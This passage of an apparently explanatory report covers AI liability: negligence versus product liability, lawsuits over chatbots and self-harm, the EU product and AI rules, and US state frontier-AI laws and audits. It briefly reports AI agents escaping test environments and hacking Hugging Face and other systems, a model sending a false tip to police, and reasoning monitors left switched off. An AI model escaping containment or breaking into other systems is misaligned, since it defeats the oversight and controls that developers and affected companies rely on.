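According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge, in ruling on fault, found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by making "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and repeatedly warning users. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's finding that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent,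 but the judge replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability.

The same reasoning applies outside defamation. The developer of the X-ray tool knows it will miss some cases of pneumonia, but that knowledge alone doesn't make releasing the tool negligent. The patient has to identify something the developer should have done differently, such as warning radiologists directly about portable scanners.

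But being "industry-leading" is not always enough, since the whole industry may be careless. The Georgia court didn't have to consider that possibility, because Walters had not shown that better precautions were available. Another plaintiff with a good expert might show that, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. The ruling did not decide whether Google was at fault.

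Expert testimony can also fail to help the side that offers it. In federal court, the judge must exclude an expert's opinion unless it probably rests on reliable methods. That may be hard to show for many AI risks, because researchers still disagree about how to measure them. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies a plaintiff would sue.

### Warnings and recalls after release

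A seller's duty of care can continue after a sale. Under Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a seller must warn about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would. The section sets four conditions, all of which must be met.

| Condition | A tool the developer hosts | A model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm | Monitoring may reveal the risk | The developer depends on reports from users and researchers |
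| The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume they don't know of the risk | It has a list of customers | It may not know who has a copy |
| A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it | It can put a message in the tool the same day | Many users will never see a notice on the download page |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | Sending the message costs very little | A public notice is cheap, but tracing every user is not |

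The X-ray tool's developer met all four conditions by April 10, when a hospital's report confirmed the weakness on portable scanners that the developer's own tests had shown. The developer knew who its customers were, and they could have asked a second radiologist to read images from those scanners. But it waited 35 days to send an alert, and the patient in the example was injured during that time.

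Some states reject or narrow this rule, and it applies only to products. If a court treats the software as a service, the patient would rely on the general duty of care, but she could use the same facts.

The duty to recall a product is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or regulator specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and regulators are usually better placed than juries to decide when a recall is worthwhile. A broad duty could also discourage improvements, because each safer model might prompt demands to recall the older ones.

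Those reasons are weaker for a hosted model, because nobody has to collect millions of objects and the developer may be able to restore an earlier version within hours. An injured person could also argue that no recall rule is needed, because continuing to run a version with a known fault is itself careless. A carmaker gives up control of a car when it sells it, but a developer that hosts a model runs it again for every customer request. This argument is largely untested.

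Even then, a developer should not always switch a faulty system off. If the X-ray tool finds many cases that tired radiologists would miss, withdrawing it completely could harm more patients than the fault does. It would be better to block images from portable scanners until the developer has fixed the tool.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will soon make a manufacturer's continuing control over its product much more important. Directive 2024/2853 expressly covers software and AI systems, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by a defect even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

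Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence where the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect comes from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the X-ray tool was safe when a hospital bought it and version 4 introduced the fault, the developer would be liable. It could also be liable for failing to issue a security update that would have kept attackers out.

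The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. This power is narrower than American discovery, but many European countries have never had a broad right to the other side's documents.

A court will presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

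Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. The parcel company's rejected applicants would have to use discrimination law instead. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which could protect a university that publishes a model's weights. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Because the test is what anyone could have known, a company can't use this defence just because its own testing budget was small.

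### What courts have ruled about chatbots

When a company asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then allow a remedy. A company that loses at this stage may still win the case.

In the best-known example, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself in February 2024 after extensive conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue, including negligence and product liability. Futurism reports that Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and said the defendants had failed to explain why a language model's output was speech.

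Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling went. The title of a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, suggests a broad change. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it remained open whether the chatbot was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* takes a middle position and reports that Conway rejected the defendants' categorical argument about software. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed, and she did so only at the first stage of the case.

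That distinction will be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design, but a harmful reply both expresses an idea and results from how the developer trained and safeguarded the model.

Garcia's case will not resolve this question, because no jury decided whether Google and Character Technologies had been careless. Judge Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle this case and several others, as Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports.

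In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue. If judges apply the same reasoning to chatbots, families could lose their product liability claims and still go to trial over whether the developer took reasonable care.

The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. In one of them, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine make separate claims for strict product liability and negligence, each covering both ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn (Raine and Raine, *First Amended Complaint*). The cases were still undecided when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on December 1, 2026.

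One of the Raines' allegations resembles the argument about the tugs' radios. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the family can show that the precaution was available. OpenAI might respond that copyrighted text is easier to recognise than suicidal intent, and that cutting off a person in distress can do harm. A jury would need expert evidence on both points.

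OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The messages are evidence that a safeguard was working, but the family could argue that so many signs of danger required a stronger response than another message.

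*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims will depend heavily on causation and on the facts of each death.

A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case while a similar one continued in state court, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The ruling was procedural, and Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI's testing or monitoring was adequate.

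### When monitoring finds a dangerous user

Other lawsuits concern what a developer must do after its monitoring has flagged a user. On February 10, 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In seven lawsuits, families of the victims allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the shooter to the authorities after her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

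OpenAI faces similar claims over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In a request to dismiss one lawsuit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In June 2026 the state of Florida sued OpenAI over a different kind of warning. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the state says the company should have told users that ChatGPT could be dangerous.

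American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

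A therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while a developer may have only an automatic alert. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a good detector flagged about 10,000 harmless conversations along with 90 harmful ones. Reporting every flagged conversation to the police would expose thousands of innocent people and waste officers' time. This objection to reporting is much weaker once trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that the threat is credible.

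The rule a court chooses will also affect how companies monitor. If liability depended only on what staff had seen, a company could reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. A court can avoid this by asking what reasonable monitoring would have found. Legislatures could also set a clear threshold for reporting. According to OPB, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said that incidents like Tumbler Ridge expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

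### Negligence or a stricter rule?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability mainly because it applies to all of a developer's risky conduct, including conduct that involves no sale. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the models. Negligence also covers a developer that lets someone steal its model's weights.

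In a product liability case, the jury focuses on the finished product and what its consumers expect, while in a negligence case it also considers the developer's procedures and the interests of bystanders. For the patient with pneumonia, the slow response to the hospital's report may be better evidence of whether the developer took enough care than the tool's overall error rate.

The main weakness of negligence law is that proving carelessness can cost more than a case is worth. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning $1 million, which makes its claim worth $500,000 on average. Proving that the developer was careless would cost $400,000, mostly for experts and document searches, and the rest of the case would cost $150,000, for a total of $550,000.

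- Expected award: 50% × $1 million = $500,000
- Cost of the case: $400,000 + $150,000 = $550,000

The family would lose $50,000 on average by suing, so it might accept a very small settlement or give up.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to deal with this. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. Courts already allow such inferences in other accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who didn't have to show what the warehouse's staff had done wrong. If the rule saved the family the whole $400,000 without changing their chance of winning, the lawsuit would be worth $350,000 to them. A stronger version of the rule would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

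The rule would do little for people injured by ordinary errors. A missed pneumonia is not a clear malfunction if the tool is known to miss 4% of cases. The rule also would not help a family prove causation, which OpenAI disputes in the Raine case.

Supporters of strict product liability want a remedy that doesn't depend on carelessness. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, summarised on the American Law Institute's blog, criticises the Restatement (Third) for defining a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's intended design. That definition suits a cracked bottle, but a harmful answer from an AI model is rarely a fault in one copy, because every copy is the same. Under the older test, a product is defective if it was less safe than consumers expected, which is easier for a user to prove.

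Ramakrishnan accepts that treating AI models as products may be justified on balance, but thinks the case is weaker than many scholars suppose. Supporters of strict liability argue that businesses can insure themselves and spread the cost of injuries among their customers. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also on the institute's blog, replies that expanding liability would make compensating victims through insurance substantially more expensive.

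Another option is to hold a developer liable for its model's actions as an employer is liable for an employee's. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable AI system would have done, which has no obvious standard. Yoshikawa (2019) proposed replacing most of these lawsuits with public insurance that pays injured people regardless of fault. Victims would be paid sooner, but developers would have less reason to be careful unless the riskier ones paid more into the scheme.

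### Do juries decide too late?

Critics of relying on lawsuits argue that courts are slow and that jurors lack the expertise to judge AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. The chatbot cases so far fit this pattern. Garcia's case ended almost two years after her son's death without a finding on care, and by December 2026 the Raines had waited more than 15 months for one. By the time of a verdict, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

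Jurors also know the accident happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who considered the decision before any flood, 24% thought the precaution was necessary, while 57% of those who knew a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking it. Dated records of a developer's reasoning can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it.

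Defenders of lawsuits reply that regulators have difficulties too. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that rules written in advance can become outdated, while a jury can consider the technology and facts of a particular case. They also think companies would find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. Jurors regularly decide difficult medical cases with experts' help, and a judge can appoint a neutral expert if the two sides' witnesses disagree too much.

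A lawsuit can also change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted the list, but the threat of similar lawsuits gives any developer a reason to improve its safeguards.

This argument supports keeping lawsuits more than it supports relying on them alone. A person whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, and a bankrupt developer cannot pay for a catastrophe even if a court finds it liable.

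### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute hopes to give judges more guidance through its ongoing project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's restatements summarise existing case law, but Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who co-leads the project, said when it began that there were still too few AI cases to summarise. The project will therefore propose principles based on the general law of negligence and product liability. Courts and legislatures will be free to ignore them, though judges often follow the institute's work.

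The other leader is Ramakrishnan, the leading defender of negligence, who could influence the result. But the institute's council and members must approve the text before it becomes an official position.

The project mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, so it should help courts with cases about a missed pneumonia or a death that followed conversations with a chatbot. It leaves defamation and privacy to the institute's other projects, so it will not settle lawsuits like Walters's and Starbuck's. Ramakrishnan's proposal to make developers liable when a careless release causes only financial loss or emotional distress is also largely outside its scope.

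## What have legislatures and regulators required?

By December 2026, the main American laws on frontier AI required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but largely let them decide how careful to be. The EU went further and required developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they found. Colorado passed a general duty of reasonable care for AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Illinois has ordered yearly outside audits starting in 2028.

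Most of these laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work. New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023, but researchers who looked for the audit results found very few.

### Three ways to write the duty

A legislature can tell companies to be reasonably careful, give them a list of things to do, or make them disclose what they are doing. These approaches would lead to different results for the hiring tool whose June update cut the pass rate of older applicants from 30% to 24%.

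Under a general standard of reasonable care, a court or regulator would ask whether the developer should have compared the two versions before releasing the update, even if lawmakers had not foreseen this fault. But companies learn what the standard requires mostly from later cases, and there are still few about AI.

A list of required steps is easier to follow and to inspect. But suppose the law required every employer to test its hiring tool within 90 days of an update. The parcel company gets about 100 older applicants a month, so it would have about 300 by the deadline, but it needs about 855 for a good chance of detecting the fall. It could complete every step on the list and still miss the fall. A better list would require the developer to run that test, but lawmakers would have to know in advance that the developer should do it.

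Disclosure costs companies the least of the three and leaves them free to improve their methods. The developer would have to tell employers that the update changed the scores. An employer with a data scientist might then investigate, while the parcel company might file the notice and continue as before.

### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

*Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024), the state's first approach, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In a case brought by the attorney general, the court would presume that a developer who had met the act's specific requirements had used reasonable care, unless the state proved otherwise.

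Deployers owed a similar duty. According to HR Dive, they had to run a risk-management programme and to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification. An impact assessment is a written review of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards.

Supporters argued that people had no other way to find out how companies were using AI to judge them. A statement of support in *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, a legislator's press release from Manny for Colorado, said the law would give workers and consumers "some basic information and safeguards" against biased or error-prone systems. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, while the employer and the developer can compare thousands, so it makes sense to require them to check for bias and errors.

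Critics said the obligations would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis shared some of their doubts when he signed the bill, and Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205* records the call for lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement.

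Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. Both chambers had agreed on the final text by May 12, and Polis signed it two days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The 2024 law never took effect, so neither its supporters nor its critics had results to cite.

The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It requires the documentation, explanations and human review described earlier. Like the 2024 law, it also requires deployers to tell people about their use of a covered tool before the tool influences a decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, however, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, if it can be corrected.

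The law largely exempts hospitals, except when they are hiring. It also largely exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, which would include the X-ray tool. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

Ordinary negligence law still requires reasonable care in Colorado after the repeal, and the Colorado General Assembly stated that complying with the new act is no defence to breaking another law. Little has changed for a patient with an untreated illness. The rejected driver loses more protection, because negligence law seldom covers a lost job offer. Discrimination law still prohibits the unfair result, but nobody has to carry out the assessment that might have revealed it.

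### California and New York choose disclosure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature rewrote in 2026 to match California's law closely. Both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and impose the heaviest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

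Neither *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, nor the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes a general duty of care. The California law includes a statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the legislature's findings, which are not binding. The New York act contains nearly the same sentence.

The binding part requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

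Illinois adopted most of the same rules in SB 315, so the three laws are easiest to compare side by side.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
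| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
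| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

Some published comparisons still give New York higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or injuries. Those come from the version that lawmakers replaced.

The laws cover a narrow set of harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. A faulty X-ray tool would probably not qualify, nor would a chatbot that encouraged 60 users, one at a time, to harm themselves.

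The laws don't apply to companies that only use or build on somebody else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. The hospital would owe no duty under the RAISE Act even if its chatbot ran on a covered model.

Even the break-ins of 2026 might not have been reportable. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the models had used deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

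The reporting deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. The 72-hour limit starts only when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has happened. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. That incident was far too small to be covered, but a large one could go unnoticed in the same way. A short deadline is therefore much more useful when the law also requires monitoring. These three laws require developers to describe how they identify incidents, but set no minimum standard for doing so.

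### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers don't yet know which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Developers choose and disclose their own methods, and the state checks what they disclose. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

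AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 requires big developers to do what they already claim to do. The obligation matters because a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. Under SB 53, it must publish and justify any change to its framework within 30 days, and it can be fined for not following the framework.

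But that fine gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises to test every model for 1,000 hours breaks the law if it stops at 900, while it is almost impossible to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing." New York's demand for detail may help a little, but developers' lawyers will still prefer vaguer wording.

The penalties are also small. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns in under 11 minutes. Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure, because all three laws require them to report incidents but the main penalty clauses name only large developers.

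### What Illinois added

Illinois's SB 315 addresses vague promises and unchecked claims by requiring an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, after the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the state should put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

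The first version of the RAISE Act that New York passed included a similar audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the requirement was removed during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

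The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. The auditor then writes a signed report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and audits
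- any material departures, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over compliance
- who carried out the audit, what they examined, how they did it and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. If state officials ask for the report, the act again entitles them to a redacted version. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public report may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

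The act's audit mainly covers compliance and internal controls. For example, if a developer's framework commits staff to reviewing alerts from internal tests within a day, the auditor can pull 50 alerts and check how long each one waited. That sample won't reveal cases where a model broke out of a test and the monitors raised no alert. The act does not require the auditor to attack the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough.

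Still, such an audit could have been useful in 2026, when OpenAI had monitors for its models' reasoning but had not switched them on for the tests that went wrong. If its framework had promised to monitor internal tests, an auditor with access to its records might well have noticed that the monitors were off. The act also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It protects employees who report dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for their reports.

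Finding auditors may be the hardest part. Latham & Watkins notes that auditing firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture would be an obvious test of the term, because it evaluates Anthropic and also runs a joint business group with it.

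A developer that skipped the audit would face a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, the first year's fine could be cheaper. But the embarrassment would probably cost a well-known company more than the audit or the fine, and a missing audit would look bad in any later lawsuit. Only the attorney general can collect these penalties, and individuals can't sue under the act.

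### California's plans for auditors

California's AB 1405, in the version that the State Assembly passed in 2025, creates a public register of AI auditors at the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must enrol before they carry out the audits it covers, and anyone can report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. A hospital or regulator could use the register to see who is in the business and who has attracted complaints. Enrolment does not test auditors' skill, so poor auditors could enrol too. Under SB 813, California could also designate outside organisations to verify AI systems.

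A bill announced in December 2026 would go further and place auditors inside AI companies, though the announcement itself doesn't require any developer to admit them. Six METR staff already work inside Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed. A statute could give auditors a right to stay even if the company dislikes their findings. The value of that right would depend on who chose the auditors, which records they could demand and whether the company could redact their conclusions.

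### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act sets out duties to act as well as duties to disclose. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing
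- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

A provider in the EU can break the law by failing to reduce a risk, even if it has described the risk honestly. In California, a developer would usually comply by describing the risk honestly and following its framework.

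The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up in 2025, gives the details of these general duties. Following the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the act. The code calls for a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A single death can therefore trigger a report, whereas the American laws generally require one only for a catastrophe or a loss of control.

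The code also asks companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could matter a good deal.

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single penalty in Illinois. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

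The EU's AI Act may soon face its first serious test. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. If the exemption applies, the EU's strictest rules would not cover the kind of activity that caused the year's best-documented incidents.

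The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems would require both providers and deployers to monitor those systems. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors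 by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But the White House announced the dates on December 3, which left four weeks to hire an auditor, and very few auditors work in this field. The standards for the controls that auditors might be expected to check are also due a month after the deadline for hiring them.

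A deadline for hiring an auditor leaves most of the difficult questions open, including how independent the auditor must be, which systems and records it can examine, and whether anyone outside the company will read its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, and a company in their position could perhaps meet the deadline by naming one of them and changing nothing. Illinois's law addresses each of these questions about auditors, however imperfectly, and the state's attorney general can sue a company. A company that ignores a voluntary accord mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

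### Will federal law override the states?

The administration has also opposed state regulation of AI. The December 2025 executive order on a national policy framework, noted in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself. Courts can strike them down and Congress can override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

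Some later proposals would replace the state laws with a similar federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026. Under this plan, Congress would write the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the same matters. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft called the Great American AI Act. In November, with the state laws in place, Ziosi still described federal policymakers as grappling with these questions.

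State laws for frontier developers are similar enough to weaken the usual argument for a single federal law, which is that companies can't cope with 50 different ones. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois's framework and reporting rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The argument is stronger for hiring and lending tools, because Colorado's approach is quite unlike its neighbours'.

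The effect on audits would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal version of SB 315 would extend yearly audits to the whole country, while a federal version of SB 53 that also overrode the states would abolish the only compulsory audit before anyone had carried one out. SB 315 offers a compromise by letting developers comply through federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, those rules must require comparable outside audits.

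### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of a compulsory AI audit. Since July 2023, it has required an independent bias audit within the past year for any automated tool that employers in the city use to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation.

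The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. At the parcel company, the ratio for older applicants after the June update would be 24% ÷ 30% = 0.8. But the city's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the company could publish results with no warning signs even if nobody had checked for age discrimination.

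In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit (about 5%), and 13 had posted the notice to candidates (about 3%).

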